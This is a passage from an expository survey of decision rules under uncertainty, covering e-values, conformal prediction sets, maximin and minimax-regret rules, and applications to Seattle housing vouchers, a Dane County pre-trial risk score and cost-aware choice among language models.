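and since the expected ratio is at most 1, the expected loss is at most 2C.

With C = 0.30 this gives 0.60, however large the losses might be. If no loss can exceed 1, the ordinary 95% certificate gives a lower limit, 0.335. Its limit is lower whenever the largest possible loss is below 6.3.

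The planner can lower the limit to (1 + γ)C, for any positive γ, by dividing losses by γE + 1 instead of E. With γ = 0.1 the limit is 0.33. But evidence against a model then reduces its weight much less. With an e-value of 20, the planner divides the model's losses by only 3, so in the example the planner would choose B even if A could lose no more than 40. With γ = 1 the limit is still 2C, but each certificate is at least as low as before, because the planner divides by E + 1. If A's possible loss is 40, its certificate falls from 2 to 1.9.

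All of this depends on where the planner sets zero on the loss scale, because adding the same amount to every loss changes the ratios. When the scale has no natural zero, Andrews and Chen use regret, which is zero for the best action.

### Choosing the level after seeing the data

A planner who lowers the confidence level until the floor looks good enough can invalidate an ordinary guarantee. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (Koning and van Meer, 2026) explains an alternative in which an e-value of *e* excludes a model at level 1/*e*, and different models can have different levels. For example, an e-value of 20 excludes a model at the 5% level, and an e-value of 100 excludes it at the 1% level.

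A planner might pick a level after looking at the data and exclude a model when its e-value is at least 1 divided by that level. Let the score be 1 divided by the level if the planner excludes the true model, and 0 otherwise, so that an error at the 5% level scores 20 and an error at the 1% level scores 100. In every sample the score is at most the e-value of the true model, so its average is at most 1. If the planner had fixed the level in advance, this would be the usual limit on the probability of error. When the planner chooses the level afterwards, it still limits how often the planner excludes the true model at small levels, but it doesn't mean that only 1% of exclusions at the 1% level are wrong. Ordinary p-values don't limit the average score in this way. If the planner always used the p-value as the level, the average would be infinite.

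The drawback is a wider region. With a normal estimate, the e-variable that reaches 20 soonest does so when the estimate is 2.45 standard errors above the model's value, whereas an ordinary one-sided 5% test rejects at 1.645. In the trial with complete records and 620 successes, the 95% floor falls from 0.595 to 0.582.

In return, the planner can use the same data to draw conclusions at many levels. A true success rate of 0.55 has an e-value of about 3,500. A rate of 0.58 has an e-value of 29, so the data exclude it at a level of 3.4%. For a rate of 0.60 the e-value is only 1.2, so a planner who wants a floor above the status quo would have to report a level of about 80%.

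E-values are also easy to combine. Koning and van Meer note that an analyst can multiply independent e-values and average any e-values, independent or not. Two independent trials with e-values of 5 and 8 against the same model give a combined e-value of 40. If the trials shared patients in some unknown way, the analyst could still report their average, 6.5.

### The payoff in a single case

Every bound so far concerns expected utility. A health service that treats thousands of people will observe an average utility close to the expected one, but a single patient either recovers or doesn't. Even if the new treatment's success rate is certain to be at least 0.52, a patient may face a 48% chance of failure.

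To bound the payoff in a single case, the planner needs a *prediction set*, which contains the next outcome with a stated probability. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 units on average, and the reduction is normally distributed across patients with a known standard deviation of 8 units.

| Patients in the trial | 95% floor for the average reduction | 95% floor for the next patient's reduction |
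|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.7 | −3.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | −3.2 |

These figures assume that the trial's average is exactly 10. A larger trial brings the floor for the average closer to 10 but hardly changes the floor for one patient, because most of the uncertainty about one patient's outcome comes from differences between people. When the outcome is either success or failure, a 95% prediction set has to include failure unless the success rate is at least 95%.

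*Conformal prediction* produces such sets without assuming a normal distribution. The analyst tests each possible value for the next outcome against the earlier outcomes and keeps the values that pass. The method assumes only that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. For example, if 99 patients have already taken the drug, the next patient's result has a 5% chance of being among the five worst of the 100. It will therefore be no worse than the fifth-worst of the first 99 with probability 95%. That 95% is an average over all patients, and the set may fail more often for some groups than for others.

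*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) studies how to act on these sets. A decision maker observes a case's features x, such as a patient's test results, chooses an action a(x), and reports a floor v(x) on the payoff. The payoff must reach this floor with probability at least 1 − α, taken over both cases and their outcomes. Subject to that condition, the decision maker aims to maximize the average floor.

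For a single case, this means choosing the action with the highest *value at risk*, which is the largest payoff that the action reaches with probability at least 1 − α. This action can differ greatly from the one that maximizes expected utility. The table lists three treatments and the months of healthy life each adds.

| Treatment | Months gained | Average | Value at risk at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|
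| A | 10 for 90% of patients, 0 for the rest | 9 | 0 |
| B | 6 for everyone | 6 | 6 |
| C | 8 for 96% of patients, −100 for the rest | 3.7 | 8 |

Treatment A has the highest average. Treatment C has the highest value at risk, because its disasters affect fewer than 5% of patients and so do not change that measure.

Kiyani and colleagues prove two results about maximin over the outcomes in a prediction set. First, if the set is all the decision maker knows and α is below one half, no other policy guarantees a higher average floor under every distribution with the required coverage. Second, even someone who knew the full distribution could do no better, by this criterion, than apply maximin to the best prediction set. As in Andrews and Chen's converse theorem, that set consists of the outcomes for which the floor is correct.

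The guarantee is an average over cases, so the floor could be wrong for half of the patients in a group that makes up 10% of the population if it were always right for everyone else. Kiyani and colleagues describe a version that must hold within each of several groups, but leave it to future work.

### Losses outside the prediction set

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, return to expected loss and ask how large it could be if the planner knows only that the set has coverage 1 − α. The worst distribution puts as much probability as it can on the most harmful outcomes. If the worst loss outside the set is larger than the worst loss inside it, the outside outcome gets probability α and the inside one gets the rest. The largest expected loss of an action is therefore

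worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

where the second term is zero if the outside loss is smaller. The planner chooses the action that minimizes this total. If the worst loss is C inside the set and 1 outside it, the formula gives C + α(1 − C), the same as Andrews and Chen's limit for adoption.

A 95% prediction set for treatment C could leave out the patients who lose 100 months. C would then score 8 − 0.05 × 108 = 2.6 months gained, so the planner would prefer B, which scores 6.

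Wang and Dobriban tested the rule on chest X-rays from a public database, using an image-recognition model that assigned each patient probabilities for four conditions. They compared it with Kiyani and colleagues' method on two sets of losses. The mild set was based on the earlier paper, and its largest loss was 10. For the severe set, they multiplied the losses from the worst mismatches by ten.

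| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 100 | 0 | 70 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 90 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Suppose the prediction set contains only pneumonia. Under maximin the patient gets antibiotics, which have no loss if the set is right. With α = 0.05 and the severe losses, Wang and Dobriban's formula gives 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 for antibiotics and 3 + 0.05 × 3 = 3.15 for more tests, so the patient gets more tests. With the mild losses, the formula gives 0.4 for antibiotics, which remain the better choice. With the severe losses, testing is better when α is above about 4.5% if the set contains only pneumonia, 3% if it contains only COVID-19, and 6% if it contains only the normal condition.

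Over 20 random divisions of the data, the two methods gave similar results with the mild losses. Wang and Dobriban's method had a slightly higher average loss but made fewer critical mistakes, meaning choices of the most harmful action for the patient's actual condition. Trusting the model's probabilities gave the lowest average loss but far more critical mistakes. With the severe losses, the average loss of Kiyani and colleagues' method rose sharply as α increased. Wang and Dobriban's method kept a stable average loss and almost eliminated critical mistakes.

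Each method also designs its own sets, which may account for part of the improvement. Wang and Dobriban therefore applied both decision rules to identical sets from three standard conformal methods. The rules performed almost equally with the mild losses, but with the severe losses, Wang and Dobriban's rule had a lower average loss when α was 5% or more.

Wang and Dobriban also built a simplified driving problem from road images. A vehicle can keep going, turn left, turn right or stop. The loss is 60 for a collision. For a turn it is 3, or 5 if the road ahead was clear, and for stopping it is 2 if the road was blocked and 6 if it was clear. If the prediction set leaves open whether the road ahead is blocked but excludes vehicles on either side, the loss is at most 5 for turning left and at most 6 for stopping, so a maximin driver turns. But the set may have missed a vehicle on the left. Allowing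 for that raises the score for turning to 5 + 60α, so stopping is better once α is above 1.7%. In the experiment, their rule did better than maximin on the same standard sets when α was 3% or more.

The rule's derivation assumes that the set has the stated coverage for every kind of case. Conformal methods generally guarantee coverage only on average, so the formula can understate the expected loss for a group whose outcomes the set often misses. The planner must also know how large the loss could be outside the set. If an action's possible loss has no upper limit there, its score is infinite for any positive α, however unlikely the extreme losses are.

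## Applications to housing vouchers, pre-trial release and language-model routing

A planner has to decide which models are possible before computing a floor, and in practice that decision can determine whether the floor is positive or negative. Studies of housing vouchers and of pre-trial release show how much the results depend on this decision by recomputing them under many different assumptions.

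### Housing vouchers in Seattle

In an experiment called Creating Moves to Opportunity, Bergman, Chetty and colleagues helped low-income families in Seattle and surrounding King County move to neighborhoods with high *upward mobility*. A neighborhood's upward mobility is roughly the average income rank that its children from low-income families reach as adults. The Opportunity Atlas, a public database, gives an estimate for each census tract, an area with a few thousand residents. The program recommended about a third of the county's 397 tracts, those with the highest estimates.

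The estimates are noisy, so some of the recommended tracts are probably worse than some that were not recommended. Two econometric analyses published in 2024 seem to conflict. Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey found that average mobility was significantly higher in the recommended tracts than in the tracts where voucher families lived. But Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, found that rankings by mobility become much less informative for areas as small as tracts. For any given tract in the county, they could not rule out at the 95% level that it belonged to the true top third, or that it belonged to the true bottom third. A summary of their work from the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, calls the programme's definition of an opportunity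 neighborhood "spurious".

An analyst can estimate a group's average precisely even when the estimate for each member is imprecise. If each tract's estimate had a standard error of 5 percentiles, the average over 132 tracts chosen in advance would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentiles. Andrews and Chen show that the two analyses are compatible, and that a planner's choice between them depends on where families move from and to.

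The action in their version of the problem is a list of 132 tracts to recommend. A model gives the true mobility θ_i of each tract, the share p_i of families who come from it and the share q_i who move to it. The average gain is

Σ (q_i − p_i) θ_i

The Atlas provides estimates of θ_i but no information about how future families will choose among the recommended tracts, so the gain would remain unidentified even if the estimates of mobility were perfect.

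Andrews and Chen limit the possible destinations with a *spread parameter* ρ, between 0 and 1. When ρ is 1, families spread evenly over all the recommended tracts. When ρ is 0.5, no tract receives more than 1/66 of the families, so families must move to at least half of the 132 tracts. When ρ is 0, all the families could move to the same tract. In the worst case, families move in equal numbers to the worst tracts on the list, and to as few of them as ρ allows.

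They treat the families' origins in two ways. With *observed origins*, the shares p_i are those of voucher households with children in 2018. With *adversarial origins*, families could come from any of the tracts that the planner did not recommend, and ρ also limits how concentrated the families can be in those tracts. In the worst case, they leave the best of these tracts.

Suppose the planner recommends four tracts with true mobilities of 50, 48, 46 and 40. The other eight tracts have mobilities of 45, 44, 43, 42, 41, 40, 39 and 38, and the average for the families' observed origins is 41.

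| ρ | Worst average destination | Gain with observed origins | Gain with adversarial origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 40 | −1 | −5 |

The planner must also allow for errors in the estimates of mobility. Andrews and Chen use a fixed-width region, so the deduction for these errors is the same for every possible list of tracts and every pattern of moves. The maximin action on this region is to recommend the 132 tracts with the highest estimates. The floor on the gain is the worst-case gain calculated from the estimates, minus the deduction, and it holds whichever of the allowed moves the families make.

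Reducing ρ lowers the floor because it makes the worst-case gain smaller, as in the table, and the deduction larger. With observed origins, the deduction has to allow for the possibility that all the families move to the tracts whose mobility the Atlas overestimates most. If all 397 estimates were equally precise, the 132 largest overestimates would average about 1.1 standard errors, and the 60 largest about 1.6.

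In King County, the 95% floor with observed origins is 4.0 rank percentiles when ρ is 1. Andrews and Chen can certify a gain as long as ρ is at least 0.45, which requires families to move to at least 60 of the 132 recommended tracts. With adversarial origins, they can certify a gain only if ρ is at least 0.8, which requires families to move to at least 106 of the recommended tracts and to come from at least 212 of the other 265 tracts.

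Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's analysis corresponds to observed origins and a ρ of 1. Their own lower limit was 3.8, but they used a different method and a two-sided interval. The analysis by Mogstad and colleagues corresponds to adversarial origins and a ρ of 0, where every family might move from the best tract off the list to the worst tract on it. To certify a gain in that case, the planner would have to know that the list is the top third, with no tract on it worse than any tract off it. The data establish that a family choosing from the list at random would gain on average, although they don't establish that any particular tract belongs on the list. The word "spurious" is therefore too strong if it means that the recommendations had no value.

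The families in the experiment moved to 46 of the 132 tracts, which suggests a ρ of at most about 0.35, or less if many of them chose the same few tracts. At 0.35, the floor with observed origins is slightly negative, so a maximin planner who could also recommend nothing, for a certain gain of zero, would not run the programme. But this floor allows for the families having chosen the 46 worst tracts on the list, and the number of tracts they used is no evidence that they did. They might have leaned towards worse tracts if housing there was cheaper. A planner with data on rents could replace ρ with a more realistic limit on where families are likely to go.

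Adversarial origins are harder to justify, because the planner can find out where voucher families live before the programme starts. In King County no tract has more than about 2.6% of them. Measured the same way as ρ, their spread is 0.14, below the 0.8 needed to certify a gain without using data on origins.

The result for King County also depends on the choice of region. With observed origins and a ρ of 0.5, the fixed-width region gives a floor of 0.4 percentiles. Andrews and Chen also tried a region that deducts more for imprecisely estimated tracts, which gives a floor of −0.6 for the same list. Each floor is valid at the 95% level if the planner chose the region in advance. King County is a relatively difficult case, since the median fixed-width floor at the same ρ is 4.5 across the 50 largest American commuting zones (groups of counties that share a labor market).

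### Changing a risk score for arrested people

In the voucher problem, the planner doesn't know how people will respond to a recommendation. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) deals with a similar difficulty in the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whether to release people before trial.

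One part of the assessment flags a risk of violence for anyone who scores four or more points on risk factors such as a violent current charge, a pending charge and earlier convictions. In an experiment with one judge, researchers randomly decided in each of 1,891 cases whether the judge would see the assessment, so they could estimate how showing it affected the judge's decisions and later violent crime.

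However, the flag follows a fixed rule. The judge never saw a flag for someone with three points, or an assessment without a flag for someone with five. The data therefore do not show how a different threshold would affect these people, and more cases under the same rule would not fill the gap. Standard methods for learning policies weight each case by 1 divided by the probability of the recommendation it received, and they fail here because the probability of any other recommendation is zero.

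The simplest set of actions keeps the points and allows a new threshold from 0 to 7. The highest total in the data was 6, so a threshold of 7 would flag nobody. Ben-Michael and colleagues assign a loss of 1 to a flag and a loss of *u* to a new violent crime, and repeat the analysis for many values of *u*.

To bound the missing effects, they assume that the effect of a given recommendation changes by at most λ for each additional point. For someone with x points, the effect on the probability of avoiding a violent crime is then at least

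the maximum, over totals x′ with data on that recommendation, of [lower confidence limit at x′ − λ × |x − x′|]

λ is the largest difference between the estimated effects at neighboring totals, multiplied by a safety factor. For people without a flag, this difference is 0.016. With a safety factor of 3, λ is 0.048, so the effect of leaving someone with five points unflagged can be at most 0.096 below the lower limit for someone with three. For people with a flag, the estimates jump by 0.433 between five and six points, which makes λ about 1.3. A λ this large barely limits the possible effects of flagging people with three points, because an effect on a probability must lie between −1 and 1 anyway. The data can therefore support raising the threshold, but they give a maximin planner hardly any basis for lowering it.

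The limits come from an 80% confidence region that covers the effects at all seven totals at once, built from an interval of about 97% for each effect. If the assumption about λ is correct, the region has 80% set coverage.

### The guarantee relative to the existing rule

Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the rule with the largest worst-case improvement over the county's existing rule. Because the county already uses the existing rule, unlimited data would reveal its expected utility. With such data, the new rule could not be worse than the existing one if the true model is in the identified set, because the planner could have kept the existing rule.

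In a finite sample, the chosen rule could be somewhat worse. With probability at least 1 − α − δ, its shortfall relative to the existing rule is at most

6B(K − 1) × [complexity + 2√(log((K − 1)/δ) / n)]

Here *K* is the number of possible recommendations, *B* is the largest utility or cost in any case, and *n* is the number of cases. The complexity term measures how easily the candidate rules can fit chance patterns in the sample. The planner needs this allowance because the method averages over the people in the sample, whose mix differs by chance from the population's.

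The allowance is very large at this sample size. With two recommendations, 1,891 cases, a loss of 7 for a violent crime and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone is about 3.3 per arrested person, whereas flagging everybody would add a loss of only 1 per person. The theorem shows that the possible shortfall shrinks as the sample grows, but its numerical guarantee is too loose to be useful for Dane County.

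The *Supplemental Appendix to "Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation"* reports simulations with samples of 500 to 2,000. The maximin rule had a higher average utility than the existing rule at every confidence level tested, and the gains were larger at lower confidence levels. A rival method that extrapolated a curve fitted to the observed outcomes did much worse than the existing rule. Because these results are averages, they do not show how often the maximin rule did worse than the existing rule in a single sample.

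### How far the learned rules depart

At the 80% level, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the county could raise the threshold from 4 to at least 6, even with a safety factor of 10, if it treats a violent crime as no more than 7 times as bad as a flag. A threshold of 6 would flag 95% fewer people. With a safety factor of 3, the maximin rule returns to the existing threshold once the county treats a violent crime as at least 13 times as bad as a flag.

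The change is so large because the flag seems to achieve little for people with five points. Showing the judge these people's assessments raised the share given cash bail by more than 30 percentage points, without a meaningful fall in violent crime. Violent crime did fall among people with six points.

The county still has to decide what the ratio should be. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Stevenson and Mayson, in which half of the respondents considered being assaulted as bad as spending between five days and six months in jail. The ratio of the harm from an assault to the harm from a month's detention would then be between about one sixth and 6, and any ratio in that range supports a higher threshold. But a flag is only a warning to the judge. If it led to a month's detention for three in ten of the people flagged, for example, the ratio of an assault to a flag would be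 between about 0.6 and 20. At the top of that range, the maximin rule with a safety factor of 3 keeps the existing threshold.

The confidence level has little effect on how the best threshold depends on the cost of violence. It matters more when the planner may also change the points for each risk factor or redesign the separate recommendation on cash bail. At the 0% level in the table, the planner treats the estimates as exact but still takes the worst case over the missing effects.

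| What the planner may change | 0% level | 80% level |
|---|---|---|
| Points for each risk factor | Also flags some new people once the cost ratio is above 12 | Flags fewer people at low ratios; no change from 14 upwards |
| Points, when the cost falls on the judge's bail decision instead of the flag | Changes the rule drastically, in response to noise | No change |
| Cash bail recommendation | Recommends cash bail for more people as the ratio rises | No change unless the ratio is very low |

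The evidence for changing the cash bail recommendation was weak. At the 0% confidence level, a high cost of violence leads the planner to recommend cash bail for people with intermediate risk scores, but even a 20% confidence region restores the existing rule. The estimates for this group depended partly on a risk score at which the assessment had recommended cash bail in only three cases.

The new points also depend on the strong assumption that each risk factor contributes separately to the effect of the flag. If pairs of factors can interact, the maximin rule keeps the existing points at any reasonable confidence level whenever a violent crime is counted as worse than a flag. A test found some evidence of such interactions among people with a flag (p = 0.067). The 80% confidence level doesn't account for possible interactions, so the case for new points is weaker than the case for a higher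 threshold.

Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that the maximin method favors the existing rule whenever the data are uninformative. When the method keeps an existing recommendation, that is therefore not evidence that the recommendation is good. They also note that the guarantee uses the policymaker's utility function, so a rule that is safe by that standard could still be worse for the people arrested.

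### Choosing a language model

Some services automatically choose which of many language models answers a user's question. Andrews and Chen study this choice with scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The only uncertainty they consider is sampling error, since enough comparisons would reveal every model's true score among Arena's users.

The action is the choice of a model, and its utility is

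score − λ × price per million tokens

where tokens are the short pieces of text that models process, and λ now converts dollars into points. From market shares on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, Andrews and Chen estimate that users will pay $9.24 more per million tokens for 100 extra points. This makes λ about 10.8 points per dollar.

In data from August 2026 on 87 non-proprietary models, GLM 5.3 had the highest estimated utility at this price weight. Mimo 2.5 was close behind and had a much smaller standard error. The rule from *Policy Learning with Confidence*, which picks the model with the highest joint lower limit, therefore chose Mimo 2.5. The lower limit for Mimo 2.5 was higher than any that the other methods could certify for GLM 5.3. A planner who minimized the largest regret over a 95% confidence region would instead choose GLM 5.3, with an upper limit on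 regret of 22.5 points, or about $2.08 per million tokens at the estimated price weight.

Every method chose GLM 5.3 at half the estimated λ and the cheaper Mimo 2.5 at double the estimate. The 95% interval for what users will pay for 100 points runs from $5.63 to $14.53, which corresponds to a λ between about 6.9 and 17.8. The certificates treat λ as known, so they leave out its uncertainty, which could affect the choice as much as the errors in the scores.

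## Rules chosen before the data are seen, compared with acting on a region

A planner who acts on a confidence region waits for the sample and then picks an action. Wald had the planner choose earlier. Before seeing any data, the planner settles on a *decision rule* d, which gives an action d(Y) for every sample Y that might occur, and judges the rule under each model by its average utility over samples:

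U(d, θ) = E_θ[U(d(Y), θ)]

Ex ante maximin selects the rule whose lowest average utility is highest, and ex ante minimax regret selects the rule whose largest average regret is smallest. Both take the worst case over every model on the initial list, without first using the sample to rule any out.

An as-if rule, which treats estimates as the truth, also maps data to actions, and Manski judges it by Wald's standard too. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2023) reports that he found in numerical experiments that such rules can perform poorly by that standard.

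The earlier trial with complete records and 620 successes illustrates such a calculation. Its estimated effect was 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.0153. Suppose the planner treats everyone whenever the estimate is positive. If the true effect is a positive number δ, the average regret is δ × Φ(−δ/0.0153), the loss from a mistake times its probability. This is largest, at 0.0026, when δ is about 0.0115. The table gives the largest average regret for three rules that use the ordinary 95% interval.

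| As-if rule | Action with 620 successes | Regret ceiling for this sample, per 1,000 people | Largest average regret, per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, everyone or nobody | Everyone | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| Minimax regret, population divided | 83% treated | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| Maximin | Nobody | 50.1 | 15.7 |

Dividing the population gives the lowest upper bound on regret in this sample. It limits the loss for every effect in the interval, but whenever the interval contains zero, it also leaves some people on the inferior treatment. Choosing the action with the lowest bound therefore does not minimize average regret.

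### Normal estimates and a known limit on the bias

Montiel Olea and colleagues study rules chosen before the data are seen, for estimates with normal errors. In the simplest case, Y is an estimate of μ with standard error σ, the effect of switching lies between μ − k and μ + k, and the planner knows k. The original trial roughly fits this case. Its estimated effect runs from −0.08 to +0.12, so Y is the midpoint, 0.02, and k is 0.10, half the share of people lost. If the planner treats the loss rate as known, the midpoint has a standard error of about 0.0136.

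No rule in this problem dominates any other. Suppose some rule dominated the planner's. For any μ between −k and k, the effect could be positive or negative. If the other rule treats more people on average at that μ, it does worse than the planner's when the effect is negative, and if it treats fewer, it does worse when the effect is positive. So it must treat the same share on average at every such μ. With normal errors, two rules can have equal averages over a whole range of μ only if they are the same rule.

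The argument holds only if k is above zero. When k is zero, the data identify the effect, and Karlin and Rubin proved in 1956 that every rule is then dominated unless it treats everyone when the estimate is above some cutoff and no one when it is below. The argument also depends on how the errors are distributed. If errors could never exceed 1 and k were 1, an estimate above 2 would prove that the effect is positive. Someone who always treated half the population could then do better by treating everyone after such an estimate.

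Ex ante maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data show. Under some models the new treatment is worse but can still produce an encouraging sample by chance, so any rule that might switch has an average recovery rate below the status quo's 0.60 under some such model. The planner keeps the status quo even if 900 of the 1,000 participants recover and the other 100 are lost. An as-if maximin planner would switch after that sample, with a 95% floor of about 0.88, because this planner drops models that make the sample very unlikely and accepts that the floor may be wrong 5% of the time. If both treatments have unknown results that could be arbitrarily bad, Montiel Olea and colleagues note that every rule is typically maximin, so the criterion gives no advice.

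### Why many minimax-regret rules exist

Ex ante minimax regret does use the data. Let m(μ) be the average share of people a rule assigns to the new treatment when the estimate has mean μ. If the effect is as high as it could be, the average regret is

(μ + k) × [1 − m(μ)]

At μ = 0 the effect could be anything from −k to +k, so no rule can have a largest average regret below k/2, and a rule that reaches k/2 must treat half the population on average there. For μ = 0 to be the worst case, the expression must also have a slope of zero at that point. Otherwise regret would be higher for some nearby μ. This gives

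1 − m(0) − k m′(0) = 0, so m′(0) = 1/(2k)

The average share treated must rise with μ at a specific rate. If the planner treats everyone when Y is positive and nobody otherwise, the rate is 1/(σ√(2π)), which is too fast when k is above σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ. For smaller k, that rule is the only minimax-regret rule.

In the trial, k is 0.10 and the cutoff is about 0.017, so the simple rule reacts too strongly. If μ were −0.019, the planner would keep the status quo in about 92% of samples even though the effect might be +0.081. The average regret would be 0.074, compared with the minimum of 0.05. In a trial of this size, k exceeds the cutoff once about 4% of participants are lost.

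Above the cutoff, many rules have the right slope. Stoye found in 2012 that the planner can treat a share of

Φ( Y / √(2k²/π − σ²) )

which is always strictly between 0 and 1. Montiel Olea and colleagues found another rule, which treats nobody if Y is below −ρ, everyone if Y is above ρ, and a share of (Y + ρ) / (2ρ) in between. Here ρ is the positive solution of

ρ = k × [1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)]

Any weighted average of these two rules is also a minimax-regret rule, so there are infinitely many. When k is far enough above the cutoff, every minimax-regret rule whose share rises with the estimate divides the population for some samples. Montiel Olea and colleagues call their rule *least randomizing* because, among symmetric rules that react most strongly to estimates near zero, it divides the population over the narrowest range of estimates.

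For the trial, ρ is practically equal to k. The table shows the recommended shares for several estimates with the same standard error.

| Estimated midpoint | Estimated effect | Stoye's rule | Least randomizing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.08 to +0.12 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.08 | −0.02 to +0.18 | 85% | 90% |
| 0.12 | +0.02 to +0.22 | 94% | 100% |
| 0.15 | +0.05 to +0.25 | 97% | 100% |

The rules have the same largest average regret, so minimax regret alone gives no reason to prefer one. But when μ is 0.12, average regret can reach about 0.015 under Stoye's rule, while it stays below 0.001 under the least randomizing rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when k is large enough relative to σ, as it is here, the least randomizing rule has lower worst-case regret at every μ except zero, where the two are equal. A planner therefore has a good reason to prefer the least randomizing rule.

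The least randomizing rule is close to the as-if rule. An as-if planner ignores sampling error and applies the fractional formula to the estimated bounds, which means using k in place of ρ. A planner who used a 95% region for the whole identified set would instead use k + 1.96σ, and the largest average regret would be about 0.0507, compared with the minimum of 0.05. So for this trial, acting on a region is only slightly worse than the best possible rule by Wald's standard.

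With complete records, the two approaches differ more. After 620 successes, the ex ante planner treats everyone, while the as-if planner who can divide the population treats 83%. Suppose the trial's volunteers might respond differently from other patients, by at most k. The estimated range for the effect includes zero once k is above 0.02, but under the least randomizing rule the planner still treats everyone until k reaches about 0.025.

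Kohei Yata extended Stoye's result to many problems with several estimates. The planner combines the estimates into one weighted sum, then applies a rule for a single estimate to that sum. For example, a government might look at studies from other countries and assume that effects differ more between countries that are less alike. As the assumed differences grow, the weights shift towards the study from the most similar country, until the government uses that study alone.

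### An objection once the data are in

Lim and Park object that a planner who chose such a rule in advance may not want to follow it after seeing the sample. They call a criterion *dynamically consistent* if the rule chosen under it beforehand always leads to an action that the planner still considers best after seeing the data.

In one of their examples, two independent studies have estimated a policy's effect, each with a standard error of 1. The effect in the target population may differ from the effect in the first study by up to 2 and from the effect in the second by up to 1. By Yata's theorem, the minimax-regret rule is to ignore the first study and adopt the policy if the second estimate is zero or higher.

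Now suppose the estimates are 5 and −0.05. The rule rejects the policy, even though the second estimate is practically zero and the first is still 1.04 after subtracting 1.96 standard errors and the full possible difference of 2. Lim and Park's confidence region, which combines both studies, runs from 1.05 to 2.90, so an as-if planner adopts the policy.

The rule ignores the first study because that study is useless in the worst case. The largest average regret, about 0.51, occurs when the target effect is +1.13 and the second study's effect is +0.13, or when they are −1.13 and −0.13. The first study's effect could be zero in both cases, and its estimate would then not help distinguish them.

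Lim and Park show that a minimax rule always selects an action that a Bayesian would choose after updating a least favorable prior, and they ask whether anyone could reasonably hold the updated beliefs. In this example, every least favorable prior puts all its probability on target effects of +1.13 and −1.13. The first study's effect can then be at most 3.13, so a person with these beliefs has to conclude that an estimate of 5 includes a sampling error of almost two standard errors.

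In another example, from Stoye, a coin toss decides which treatment each of 1,100 people gets. Under the minimax-regret rule, the planner adds the successes on the new treatment to the failures on the old one, and adopts the new treatment if the total is more than half the number of people. Suppose 99 of 100 people succeed on the new treatment and 550 of 1,000 on the old. The total is 99 + 450 = 549, one short of half, so the planner keeps the old treatment, even though the new treatment's success rate was 44 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 2 points.

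If fair coin tosses decided who got the new treatment, it would almost never go to only 100 of 1,100 people, so this sample is a weak argument against a rule designed for that kind of assignment. But smaller imbalances are common, especially in subgroups.

Lim and Park found such cases in data from an experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues published in 2020. Many of the 500 Saudi men in the experiment underestimated how many other men supported women working outside the home. The researchers told half of the participants the true figure. Each man then chose between a cash bonus and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The information raised the share who chose the service from 23.5% to 32.0%.

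Lim and Park divided the men into overlapping subgroups by up to three characteristics at a time and applied the minimax-regret rule to each. In 18 subgroups the rule led to withholding the information even though a one-sided test favored providing it, 2 at the 5% level and 16 at the 10% level. In one of these subgroups, 7 of 30 informed men signed up, compared with 1 of 16 uninformed men. The rule adds the 7 informed men who signed up to the 15 uninformed men who did not, and the total of 22 is less than half of the 46 men, so the information is withheld. The total was low because most men in both groups did not sign up and the informed group was larger. The as-if minimax-regret rule for a yes-or-no choice depends only on the sign of the estimated effect, and it led to providing the information in all 18 subgroups.

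These results show that the conflict can occur in real data, but they are not good evidence that the information worked in those 18 subgroups. Lim and Park searched many overlapping subgroups, and such a search will turn up some low p-values by chance. A planner can also avoid the conflict without giving up Wald's standard because, as Lim and Park note, following the sign of the estimate is itself a minimax-regret rule in large samples.

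### Axioms for as-if rules

Lim and Park also propose criteria that are dynamically consistent by construction. Their maximin version assumes that the planner has a probability distribution over the samples that might occur, and a set Q_Y of distributions over models to use after each sample Y. The planner chooses the rule d that maximizes

the average over samples Y of [ the lowest expected utility of d(Y) over Q_Y ]

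The as-if rule is the special case in which Q_Y contains every distribution over the models in the confidence region. Each term involves only one sample, so if every rule is available, the planner can maximize the terms one at a time, and the probabilities of the samples do not affect the action.

Three axioms characterize this maximin version when there are finitely many models and samples:

1. For bets whose payoff depends only on the data, the planner maximizes expected utility.
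2. If two plans differ only in what they prescribe after one particular sample, the choice between them does not depend on what both prescribe after other samples.
3. After each sample, the planner's preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maximin.

For regret, Lim and Park use seven of Stoye's axioms, a condition similar to the second one above, and a requirement that choices between bets on the data do not depend on the other options on the menu.

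The two approaches differ on the second axiom. An ex ante planner adds up the regret that a rule produces under each model over all samples, so a mistake after one sample matters more if the rule already does badly after other samples under the same model. The axiom rules out this reasoning. The axioms also do not require Q_Y to have any minimum coverage, so a planner could satisfy all of them while using a region that almost never contained the true model. The reason to use a 95% region is its performance over repeated samples, so an as-if planner still relies on ex ante reasoning to construct the region.

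### What an average over samples controls

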